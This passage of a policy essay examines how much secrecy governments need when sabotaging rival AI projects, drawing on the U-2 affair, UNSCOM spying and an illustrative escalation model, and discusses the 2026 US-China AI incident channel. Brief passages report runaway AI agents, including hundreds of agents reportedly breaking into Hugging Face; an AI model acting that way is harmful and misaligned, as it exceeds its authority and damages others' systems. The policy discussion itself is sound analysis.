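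This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the uncertainty, but it does not explain how a government would find out whether sabotage had worked. Inspections might provide some of the missing data, but a state that permitted them would give up much of the secrecy that makes evaluation difficult. Even if deterrence does not require attribution, an evaluator still has to know whether sabotage caused a particular delay.

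Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival keeps racing, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project and would confirm its hostile intentions by doing so. This makes the strategy hard to prove wrong. A rival that slows down counts in favour of MAIM, and so does one that refuses and builds stronger defences. Yet a company might improve its security only because criminals or spies had stolen from it. An honest test requires stating in advance what result would count as failure, such as a rival reaching a given level of capability on schedule despite repeated attacks.

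*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies two assumptions behind using force to stop dangerous AI, namely that outsiders can monitor progress towards it and that a successful attack prevents the dangerous system from being developed. Barzashka's doubt about Stuxnet also applies to the second assumption, because the victim can learn from an attack where its weaknesses are. If a laboratory lost one training run and then rebuilt its security, the attack might slow it for six months but make it much harder to spy on for years.

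Outsiders may have better evidence about AI than they had about centrifuges in one respect, because companies release many of their models and anyone can test them. Arnold notes that leading Chinese firms increasingly publish models openly, which gives foreign analysts some view of their progress. A sudden drop in the quality or frequency of releases after an attack would be only weak evidence that the attack had worked, since a company can keep its most capable model for internal use, and a state that feared sabotage might order it to do so.

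### Whether open debate and secret reviews do better

Defenders of secrecy can point out that open debate also produces bad judgments. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), by the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann, examines the debate before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to the marketplace of ideas theory, democracies make better decisions about war because public argument weeds out false claims. Public argument failed to do so before the invasion, and the Bush administration persuaded most Americans that Iraq was a growing threat, although the available evidence for its main claims was weak.

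Kaufmann gave several reasons. The administration controlled the intelligence agencies and could choose what to release, and the public tends to defer to presidents on foreign policy. The press, independent experts and the opposition party did too little to challenge the claims, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made people more willing to believe in new dangers. Openness was not enough. Thirty-three international relations scholars argued against the war in a New York Times advertisement in September 2002, with little apparent effect.

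But secrecy was part of this failure too. Officials claimed Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges than anyone else in the government, thought the tubes were probably for rockets. A classified assessment recorded their dissent. The public version mentioned that some specialists disagreed but did not identify them, so readers could not tell how much weight to give their view.

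The openness of the war also made the mistake easier to discover. The government had publicly stated its reasons for invading, and American inspectors could search the country afterwards. In January 2004 the man who had led the search told Congress that "we were almost all wrong" about Iraq's weapons, and in July a Senate committee published a long criticism of the intelligence. Kaufmann's article appeared that summer. None of this came in time to prevent the war, but voters had most of the relevant facts when they re-elected President Bush in November.

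A better argument for secrecy is that officials may be more candid in a classified review, because they need not worry about embarrassing the government in public. In 2012 and 2013 the CIA studied its own record of arming foreign rebels while President Obama was deciding whether to help those in Syria. The New York Times reported in 2014 that the study found such efforts had mostly failed, and that it had made the White House more sceptical. Obama nonetheless approved a programme to arm and train Syrian rebels in 2013. The public debated Syria without access to the study's findings.

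The Bay of Pigs survey was also candid. Kirkpatrick accused his own agency of gambling on an invasion it had little reason to think would succeed. He recommended that analysts with no part in covert operations estimate each major plan's chances of success, and that a board including Pentagon and State Department officers reassess them periodically. This would have given presidents more independent advice, though all of the assessors would still have worked for the executive branch.

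But the survey had limits that an outside inquiry might have avoided. It judged only the CIA's decisions, so it did not examine the president's part in the disaster. The inspector general's motives were also open to question, because colleagues suspected him of wanting Bissell's job, and he gave a copy to the agency's incoming director before he gave one to the current director. Bissell's assistant Tracy Barnes, who had helped to run the operation, wrote a formal rebuttal arguing that the landing might have succeeded if Kennedy had not cancelled that morning's air strike. Warner thinks that both documents missed important lessons, and that the dispute over them kept most of the CIA's leaders from understanding what had gone wrong.

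Hardly anyone else could settle the argument. The CIA made 20 copies of the survey, expecting to send some to a board that advised the president, but had distributed only a few by February 1962, according to a memo filed with the CIA's *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961). Deseret News' *Secret Document Blames CIA for Bay of Pigs* (1998) reports that many CIA officials and Cuban exiles blamed the defeat on Kennedy's failure to approve air strikes. Warner suggests that a generation of CIA officers kept believing one more strike would have saved the exiles.

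The political scientist Michael Colaresi defends delayed disclosure as a way to hold officials to account, but here the delay was too long. The survey stayed secret for 37 years, until the National Security Archive, a research centre at George Washington University, obtained it after a two-year fight under the Freedom of Information Act (The GW Hatchet, *Gelman houses last surviving copy of Bay of Pigs document*, 1998). By then Eisenhower, Kennedy, Bissell and Allen Dulles, who led the CIA during the invasion, were all dead.

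## The legitimacy of later agreements

Two governments that have secretly attacked each other's AI projects may eventually want to stop, or to agree on limits to what either builds. Such an agreement could be legitimate in at least three senses. It has legal validity if it binds both states under international law, domestic support if enough voters and legislators in each country accept it, and mutual trust if each government expects the other to keep its word.

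States sometimes comply with a treaty they have not ratified. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the treaty never came into force. Both countries still kept roughly to its limits until 1986.

Earlier sabotage would seldom make an AI agreement invalid. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it through the unlawful threat or use of force. A missile strike on a data centre would count as force, but lawyers disagree about cyberattacks that destroy nothing physical. A state can also challenge a treaty if the other side tricked it into signing. A negotiator who falsely denied the sabotage would therefore give the rival a better case than one who said nothing.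 States have rarely succeeded in invalidating a treaty on either ground.

Concealment is more likely to damage domestic support and trust, partly because the public may never see the danger an agreement is meant to end. The public did see the danger of nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, and one of them died. Scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth, and people in many countries demanded an end to testing. In 1963 the US Senate voted 80 to 19 to approve a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones.

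Corrupted training runs would give campaigners nothing like this to point to. Voters would see the burdens of an agreement, such as limits on their country's AI companies and foreign inspectors in its data centres, but not the attacks it would stop. Their government could explain those attacks only by admitting it had hidden them.

### The U-2 affair

Exposure can also discredit negotiators, as it did in 1960. The CIA had begun sending U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union in July 1956 to photograph bombers and missiles. The planes flew at about 70,000 feet, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Soviet radar tracked the first flights, and Moscow protested within days. The United States replied that no US military aircraft had been there, which was true only because the CIA ran the flights with civilian pilots.

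About two dozen flights crossed Soviet territory over four years. After its early protests, the Soviet government mostly kept quiet. Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father did not want to reveal that his air defences could not stop the flights. The American public was therefore one of the main groups that did not know about them.

In February 1960 President Eisenhower told his advisers that his reputation for honesty was his greatest asset for a coming summit, and that he would lose his effectiveness if the Soviet Union put a captured U-2 on display in Moscow. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were due to meet in Paris on 16 May. Eisenhower nevertheless allowed one more flight, provided it took place by 1 May.

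On that day a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, and Soviet authorities captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. American officials assumed he was dead. NASA announced that a weather research plane had gone missing over Turkey. On 5 May Khrushchev said that his forces had shot down an American plane, but deliberately left out that the pilot had survived.

The Americans then added details to their story. NASA said the pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen supply, and showed reporters a U-2 painted with NASA markings. A State Department spokesman said nobody had deliberately tried to violate Soviet airspace. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot and the wreckage. The State Department admitted that the plane had probably been spying, but claimed that nobody in Washington had authorised the flight. Four days later Eisenhower publicly accepted responsibility and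 called such spying "a distasteful but vital necessity".

In Paris, Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower condemn the flights, punish those responsible and promise not to repeat them. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped and would not resume, but he refused to apologise. Khrushchev walked out and the summit collapsed. He also withdrew an invitation for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union in June.

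The collapse also hurt negotiations on a nuclear test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been talking in Geneva since October 1958 and had stopped testing during the talks. By the spring of 1960 they were close to agreeing in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which instruments could not reliably detect, and to suspend those for a limited time. The length of the suspension and the number of inspections each year were still unsettled, and the leaders planned to discuss both in Paris. The Geneva talks continued after the summit but made little progress. In July the Soviet delegation offered three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted about twenty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

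Historians disagree about how much the U-2 affair changed. Those who consider it decisive can cite both Eisenhower and Khrushchev. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, recalled the president saying that the affair had ruined his efforts to end the Cold War. In 1969 Khrushchev told a visiting American doctor that he had no longer been in full control after the plane was shot down, because the incident strengthened those in Moscow who opposed better relations.

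Sceptics answer that the summit was already likely to fail. The Western leaders were not prepared to give Khrushchev what he wanted on Berlin, and his speeches in April suggest that he knew it, so he may have used the plane as an excuse to leave. A test ban also had powerful opponents in the Pentagon and needed two-thirds of the Senate. The affair probably ended whatever chance Eisenhower had of reaching an agreement before he left office, but no one can know how good that chance was.

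A defender of secrecy could argue instead that Eisenhower wrecked the summit by admitting his role, since Khrushchev had put up with the flights for years and said on 7 May that he was willing to believe Eisenhower had not known about this one. But to keep denying his role, Eisenhower would have had to tell Americans that officials could send spy planes over a nuclear power without the president's permission. The earlier lies had left him with only bad choices. If his government had refused to comment from the start, Khrushchev could still have displayed the pilot, but he could not have caught the president's spokesmen inventing a weather flight. Eisenhower later told the journalist David Kraslow that the lie was his greatest regret as president.

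### American spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

Most serious limits on weapons require inspections, and secret hostile acts can make inspectors look like spies or saboteurs. Soviet leaders were suspicious even before the U-2 affair. Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each country let the other photograph it from the air, and Khrushchev rejected the idea as espionage. In Iraq during the 1990s, the suspicion that inspectors were spies was partly correct.

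After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq complied. UNSCOM had no spies or satellites, and governments lent it most of its experts. The United States also flew U-2s over Iraq for UNSCOM, this time openly.

Iraqi security units kept moving documents and equipment before inspectors arrived. In 1996 UNSCOM began secretly intercepting the units' radio messages to learn how they did it. The method was deceptive, but it served the task the Security Council had set.

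In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed for UNSCOM's remote cameras, and had used them to intercept Iraqi military communications without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other governments had pressed inspectors for information outside their mandate, including about Saddam Hussein's movements.

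The units that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so information about them was useful for attacking his government as well as for disarming Iraq. In December 1998, shortly after UNSCOM withdrew its staff, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included the headquarters and barracks of these units. The first press reports of American spying through UNSCOM appeared in January 1999.

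Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it could now quote American newspapers in support. It refused to let UNSCOM back in, and Russia demanded changes in UNSCOM's leadership. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return. Iraq did not admit his inspectors until November 2002.

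The breakdown had other causes besides the exposure. Iraq had stopped cooperating in October 1998, before the reports appeared, and inspections had not brought it the relief from economic sanctions that it wanted. But the reports made it much harder to argue that Iraq should let the same organisation return. During the four years without inspectors, outsiders had far less evidence to check American claims about Iraqi weapons.

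### Secrecy about negotiations and secrecy about hostile acts

Secrecy can also help governments reach agreements. The political scientist David Stasavage argued this in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), using a formal model of bargaining. In his model, negotiators represent voters who are not sure whether the negotiators share their interests. When the voters can watch, a negotiator has a reason to take a hard line to look loyal, even if a compromise would serve the voters better, so the talks are more likely to fail. In private, negotiators have less reason to posture, but voters lose a chance to find out whose interests the negotiators are serving.

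An American negotiator discussing limits on AI with China would face this pressure. If the public could hear every exchange, a senator could accuse the negotiator of weakness just for asking what China would accept in return for inspections. Private talks would let both sides explore such trades. Stasavage's argument still allows them to publish the result, which Kennedy did not do with the trade over the Jupiter missiles. Legislators can judge a published treaty without having heard each offer.

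A second argument concerns violations of an existing agreement. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that publicising a violation can weaken the rules, although people usually assume that publicity helps enforce them by shaming the violator. A state that learns of another's violation may feel less safe, expect the rules to collapse and decide to break them too. A government that discovers a violation may therefore do more good by keeping it quiet and applying pressure in private. Carnegie and Carson found that American officials sometimes hid intelligence about nuclear programmes for this reason.

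Their argument applies best to agreements with many members. If thirty countries had agreed to limit the size of training runs and the United States found that one had exceeded the limit, announcing the violation might persuade several others to exceed it too. In an agreement between only the United States and China, the state most likely to respond to a violation would be the one that had discovered it, so keeping the violation secret would not restrain any other state.

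Silence about violations also weakens democratic accountability at home. From 1985, American law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device before it could receive aid. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so until 1990 despite growing evidence of Pakistan's progress, while the United States and Pakistan were helping Afghan rebels fight the Soviet army. Pakistan kept cooperating, but Congress was relying on certifications that left out some of what the intelligence agencies knew.

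Neither argument shows that a government should hide its own attacks from its citizens. Stasavage writes about offers made during talks, and Carnegie and Carson write about a government deciding whether to reveal someone else's violation. A government that conceals its own sabotage is hiding conduct that the agreement may be meant to stop.

Concealed attacks do not always prevent an agreement. The Korean armistice of 1953 ended a war in which both superpowers had kept quiet about Soviet pilots, and their silence may have made the armistice easier to sign. But an agreement not to sabotage AI projects would depend heavily on each side's honesty about sabotage, whereas the armistice did not depend on either government's honesty about the pilots.

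### Openness as reassurance

Brandon Yoder and William Spaniel explain in *Costly Concealment* (2022) why openness can make a rival feel safer. A hostile state that pretends to be friendly must hide its real plans, which can be a serious burden. It has to keep useful people out of its discussions, give up the public support it would need for an ambitious policy, and guard against leaks. If the burden is heavy enough, some hostile states will not bother to pretend, so a state that behaves in a friendly way is more likely to mean it. Friendly statements can therefore be informative, though scholars have often treated them as worthless because a hostile state can make them too.

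This example uses illustrative numbers that are not from their article. A government thinks there is a one-in-two chance that its rival is hostile. If hiding hostile plans is so easy that every hostile state does it, friendly behaviour leaves that estimate unchanged. If hiding them is so difficult that only one hostile state in five tries, friendly behaviour lowers the estimate to one in six.

This theory fits sabotage of AI projects poorly if a small team can carry it out, because a secret that few people share is easy to keep. A state's friendly statements about AI would then reassure nobody. The state could make its statements more convincing by making its secrets harder to keep, for example through a law requiring it to disclose sabotage operations after a fixed period, or through overseers with their own technical staff. Rules that help citizens hold a government to account could therefore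 also reassure a rival state.

The method has limits. Chinese officials may not believe that American overseers learn much, and the history of notice to Congress would give them some reason to doubt it. China also has no opposition party or independent press that could expose a secret policy, so its friendly statements would reassure Americans less. A government might refuse to open up first if it expected nothing in return.

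### Proposed limits on AI development

Barnett and Scher (2025) describe one ambitious agreement in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction if companies built it with present methods. They want governments to build, and eventually use, an "Off Switch", their term for the legal, technical and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide.

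They compare this with a world much like MAIM, where threats of sabotage keep progress slow. They rate the risk of war as high in that world and low under an internationally agreed halt, although these ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The sabotage regime needs less cooperation, but it works only if AI projects are secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists without keeping out a rival state.

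Barnett and Scher suggest that credible promises of non-aggression, or a way of sharing AI's benefits, could move states from mutual threats to a verified agreement. Past secret attacks would make a promise of non-aggression harder to believe. If each state had planted hidden software in the other's data centres, a promise to stop would leave that software in place. To remove the danger, each would have to tell the other where to look, and so admit to operations that its own citizens might not know about.

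Verification would raise the same suspicions as UNSCOM did. To check that a company had not exceeded a limit on training, inspectors would need to count its chips and perhaps read records of how the chips had been used. Those records could reveal how the company designs its models, and a device installed to monitor the chips could also disrupt them. A government that had already lost training runs to sabotage would have good reason to refuse such a device. It might accept one if engineers from both countries had built and examined it together, and if the inspectors did not work for the rival. UNMOVIC adopted the second safeguard only after the damage to UNSCOM.

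### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China are far from an agreement of this kind. They first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023. At a meeting in Switzerland the next year, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". If American sabotage of a Chinese AI project came to light, it would seem to confirm that suspicion.

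The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when the power of Anthropic's new Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

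On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "Super Intelligence". Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

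Neither statement says whether the channel covers sabotage by a state, and the available evidence suggests that it does not. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the White House document does not define the incidents that would require using the channel or name the agencies that would run it. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned two risks: AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he later said the channel would let either government swiftly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Bessent's description does not require a state that had corrupted its rival's training run to warn the rival about the attack.

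Outside experts also think mainly of accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson counts deliberate attacks using AI as one of two types of incident, but that is her own classification, and it would leave out sabotage that did not use AI, such as a bribed employee damaging a cooling system.

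This narrow scope matches the dangers the public has seen. By September, newspapers had reported that hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Voters could therefore understand why a government would want to warn China about a runaway agent, but they had no comparable reason to ask for rules against state sabotage.

#### Developments since September

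Bessent said on 10 November that the governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later there was still no public information about the channel's staff, the threshold for an alert or how either side should respond to one. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

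Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Reports of his interview and of the Chinese account do not mention any decision on how the incident channel would work, or indicate whether the meeting counted as the exchange due that month.

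The understanding on military AI is hard to assess. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, says the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Private talks may have helped the presidents reach the understanding, but legislators cannot examine an agreement that has no published text, and neither state could easily prove that the other had broken it.

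The Shenzhen meeting offers some support for leaving accusations out of negotiations. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, and Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier. Trump said he did not raise the Nvidia matter with Xi, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China denies the spying allegation. The two leaders could evidently set the allegation aside and keep talking, but American voters had read about it and could judge Trump's decision not to raise it.

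#### Whether the channel should cover sabotage

Keeping the channel narrow has a practical justification. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take lessons from a 1998 agreement under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. A demand that each government discuss its sabotage might end the talks before they prevent any accidents.

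But leaving sabotage out also makes accidents harder to handle. If a Chinese laboratory's model began to behave dangerously after American agents had secretly corrupted its training, Beijing might use the channel to report a malfunction. American officials who knew the cause would have to admit the sabotage, say nothing while Chinese engineers looked in the wrong place, or lie. If the truth came out later, Chinese officials would have reason to distrust every other message sent through the channel, including a truthful warning about a runaway model.

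Rivals can discuss deliberate acts without publicising each one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The agreement barred their navies from simulating attacks on each other's ships or otherwise endangering them. Its text was public, so legislators and voters could read the rules. Officers from the two navies met privately every year to review incidents, even when relations were at their worst in the 1980s. However, the navies could see each other's ships, whereas a government whose training run fails may not know whether a rival caused the failure.

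## How much secrecy the escalation benefit requires

The American and Soviet navies published their rules for encounters at sea and discussed each incident privately. Governments that sabotage each other's AI projects could similarly make some facts public, share others with a few legislators, and keep the rest secret for several years. How much they can safely reveal depends on who has to stay uninformed for the conflict to remain small.

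### Whose ignorance limits escalation

In Austin Carson's theory, secrecy limits escalation largely by sparing leaders the public pressure that follows when an attack becomes widely known. This can work even if the rival's leaders know exactly who attacked them, as American intelligence did in Korea. Hiding an attack from those leaders too serves a different purpose, which is to stop their engineers from finding and repairing the damage.

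Whether the secrecy must extend to legislators is harder to judge. A hawkish senator who learned of an attack might press the president for a stronger response, or leak the news to force one. But a few legislators who are barred from discussing the attack publicly cannot rouse millions of voters.

Voters can create that pressure when their own country is the victim, since they may demand retaliation. When a democracy is the attacker, the danger comes from public anger in the rival state. Suppose American agents corrupt a training run in China. Few Americans would call for war, but their government cannot tell them about the operation without also telling the Chinese public. It can, however, tell a committee of Congress without telling anyone in China. The danger of escalation is therefore a much weaker reason to keep secrets from legislators than from voters.

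The facts also differ in how much anger they cause. People demand retaliation for a particular attack, usually a recent one, and a law that permits sabotage under stated conditions doesn't identify a victim. Old attacks cause much less anger. When Soviet veterans began to speak publicly about the air war over Korea, around the end of the Cold War, there was no serious call for revenge. Carson's theory therefore gives a government reason to keep specific attacks from the public while the news could still worsen a crisis, but much less reason to hide the policy or to keep the files closed for forty years.

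### Five levels of disclosure

The table starts from total secrecy, in which the government declares no policy, briefs no legislators and sets no date for release. The other rows show what each option adds. "Open attribution" means publicly naming the state behind an attack, which for a government's own attacks would mean admitting them.

| Option | Accountability recovered | Escalation risk added |
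|---|---|---|
| Total secrecy | None, unless someone leaks | None at first, but exposure would come as a complete surprise |
| Closed oversight | A few legislators can question the plan and object | Small, because a few more people could leak |
| Public policy, secret operations | Voters can debate the policy and reject it | Uncertain, because the policy could deter the rival or anger it |
| Delayed disclosure | Voters can judge particular operations later | Small if relations are calm at the time, larger if the conflict continues |
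| Open attribution | Voters can judge the response to an attack while it is still happening | Largest, because pressure to retaliate begins at once |

Closed legislative oversight reduces the escalation benefit only slightly, because the public knows no more than before. How much democratic accountability it restores depends on whether legislators hear about an operation early enough, and with enough technical help, to challenge it.

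A state that has announced its readiness to sabotage AI projects becomes the obvious suspect whenever a rival's training run fails, even if a coding mistake caused the failure. A private channel for denying involvement would help, provided that the rival had found earlier denials to be true.

With delayed disclosure, the release date may fall during a crisis. A law could let a court or an independent panel, rather than the officials with something to hide, postpone publication for six months at a time. A fixed date also affects officials before it arrives, because they know while planning an operation that voters will eventually read about it.

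These options can be combined. A government could declare its policy, brief a committee on each operation and publish the facts after a few years, without admitting to any recent attack.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows what the argument for secrecy depends on. All the numbers in it are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that:

- serious escalation follows 1% of the operations that stay secret
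- it follows 4% of the operations that a government carries out openly
- it follows 6% of the operations that a government hides but someone exposes, since people are angry about the concealment as well as the attack
- someone exposes 30% of hidden operations

A government that starts a secret operation does not know whether it will stay secret. The risk it takes is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs:

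0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%

A secret operation has a 2.5% chance of leading to serious escalation, compared with 4% for an open one, but nearly three-quarters of that 2.5% comes from operations that someone exposes. The advantage applies to each operation, and secrecy may tempt leaders to carry out more of them. A hundred open operations would lead to four serious escalations on average, and so would 160 secret ones. If secrecy raises the number of operations by more than 60%, it causes more escalation than it prevents.

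The result changes a good deal with the inputs. The last column shows how much the number of operations could grow before secrecy lost its advantage.

| Change to the assumptions | Risk of a secret operation | Growth that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 60% |
| Someone exposes only 10% of operations | 1.5% | 167% |
| Someone exposes 50% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Exposure is no worse than openness (4%) | 1.9% | 111% |
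| Exposure is twice as dangerous (12%) | 4.3% | No advantage to begin with |
| Open operations are half as dangerous (2%) | 2.5% | No advantage to begin with |

With the other figures unchanged, secrecy no longer has an escalation benefit once more than 60% of operations are exposed. In survey experiments, Americans were less eager to retaliate when the victim discovered an attack late or was unsure of the culprit. If that holds for sabotaged training runs, the 4% in the last row may be too high for an open operation.

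Now suppose the government briefs a few legislators before each operation, and that their knowing about it raises the chance of exposure from 30% to 32%. The risk becomes:

0.68 × 1% + 0.32 × 6% = 2.6%

The briefing raises the risk per operation from 2.5% to 2.6%. If the legislators persuade the president to drop about 4% of the operations, the total risk returns to its original level, because 96 operations at 2.6% are about as dangerous as 100 at 2.5%. They could stop fewer if they chose the most dangerous ones. If the briefings leaked badly and raised exposure to 40%, the risk per operation would be 3%, and legislators would have to stop about 17% of operations to offset it.

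Estimating the risk of combining a declared policy, briefings and delayed disclosure requires more guesses. Suppose the declared policy makes the rival more suspicious, adding half a percentage point to the risk of operations that stay secret, and publishing the facts later adds another half point. The declared policy also lowers the risk after exposure from 6% to 5%, because voters already knew what their government was prepared to do. With the briefings included, the risk is 0.68 × 2% + 0.32 × 5%, or just under 3%. On these numbers, the government would keep more than two-thirds of secrecy's advantage over open operations while letting voters judge the policy and, eventually, the results.

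The model treats operations as independent, but real ones seldom are. Investigators who find one piece of hostile software often find others. If each operation independently had a 30% chance of exposure, a campaign of ten would have a 97% chance of at least one exposure. The model also leaves out the rival, which may answer a secret attack with several of its own. It counts a month of blackouts and a war as the same kind of event, "serious escalation."

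The model also leaves out the benefits of the operations. An operation that legislators stopped might have prevented a disaster, or it might have wrecked a harmless project. The model compares only secret and open sabotage, but no sabotage may be better than either.

The calculation gives no weight to democratic accountability. If two policies carried the same risk of escalation, the model would rank them as equal even if citizens had approved one and never heard of the other. The combined policy raises the risk of serious escalation by about half a percentage point per operation, or roughly one more serious escalation in every 200 operations. People can reasonably disagree about whether the ability to judge their government justifies that added risk.

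### Whether later disclosure strengthens a democracy

Michael Colaresi argues that a country can be both accountable and strong. His theory starts from the dilemma that leaders need secrecy to protect the country but can also use it to hide mistakes and abuses. Citizens who cannot tell which is happening have good reason to withhold money and support, even from a government that is using secrecy properly.

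Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, proposed retrospective oversight as a way out of the dilemma. If people outside the executive can investigate and publish the facts later, leaders who abuse secrecy must expect to be caught. Citizens can then trust current secrets more, and their government gets the support it needs to compete with rivals. Colaresi identified three institutions that make this possible: freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislative oversight powers, and a free press. He compiled new data on these institutions to compare democracies with and without them.

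He developed the argument in his book *Democracy Declassified* (2014). He found that democracies with retrospective oversight spend more on their armed forces, have more public support for military action and succeed more often in international crises, according to a summary in *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis* by Sam Bell and Carla Martinez Machain.

If Colaresi is right, a law requiring the release of records of sabotage operations after a few years would help the government that passed it. But his findings come from comparing countries, and those with strong oversight may differ in other ways that help them win, such as richer economies or more professional armies. Bell and Martinez Machain also knew of no earlier study that had tested the theory's assumption that governments with strong oversight can keep more hidden at the time. Higher military spending and more support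 for war are also odd measures of a healthy democracy, because they reflect citizens' trust in their leaders whether or not the leaders deserve it.

Another objection is that delayed disclosure comes too late. Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* accepts that later revelations can frighten presidents. Watergate forced Richard Nixon to resign, and the Iran-Contra affair reduced Ronald Reagan's popularity and some of his power to get laws passed. But the essay concludes that Congress has to examine the executive's actions when they happen. This is persuasive for sabotage of an AI project, since a report published five years later cannot undo a war the sabotage caused. It is a reason to keep delayed disclosure and add closed oversight.

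Helga Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, writes in her review of the book that politicians and citizens in every democracy widely "abdicate" on covert operations, because most of them do not much want to know. Some of the people who do know regret this, since they have to carry the responsibility alone. If she is right, publishing the files will achieve little unless someone has a reason to read them.

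The opposition party usually has such a reason. Sagar points out that elections work as a check only if voters, or the incumbent's rivals, have the information they need to judge the incumbent. The check therefore depends on how long disclosure is delayed. American rules call for the automatic declassification of most historically valuable records after 25 years, with broad exemptions for intelligence. By then, few of the responsible officials are still running for office. With a delay of four or five years, the facts would often reach voters while those officials or their party were still seeking votes, but the rival state's leaders might also still be in power.

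### The American exposure of Chinese hackers in August 2026

Colaresi's theory concerns facts that governments release late, but governments sometimes reveal an attack while the conflict continues. On 26 August 2026, American officials announced that they had seized internet domains that two Chinese hacking platforms depended on. One platform, QScan, infected household devices such as routers and security cameras. The other, QTRouter, passed attacks through those devices to make the attacks seem to come from other countries.

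According to the Justice Department (2026), a company in Nanjing employed the state-sponsored hackers who built both platforms, and their targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the Senate. Both platforms stopped working because the seized domains were written into their software. The Indian Express reports that the company's clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military.

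The Chinese government responded verbally the next day, when foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong", according to the Global Times article *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026). Lin also repeated an accusation that the National Security Agency had attacked China's National Time Service Center and prepared to disrupt it, and complained that Washington had never responded.

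A month later, the two governments announced their dialogue on AI. On 8 October the United States exposed a second set of tools, which it linked to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company with government contracts. China's response was again restrained. A spokeswoman condemned hacking and misinformation but said China wanted to tackle such risks with the United States, according to Cybernews' *US targets alleged China-linked hacking network with domain seizures*.

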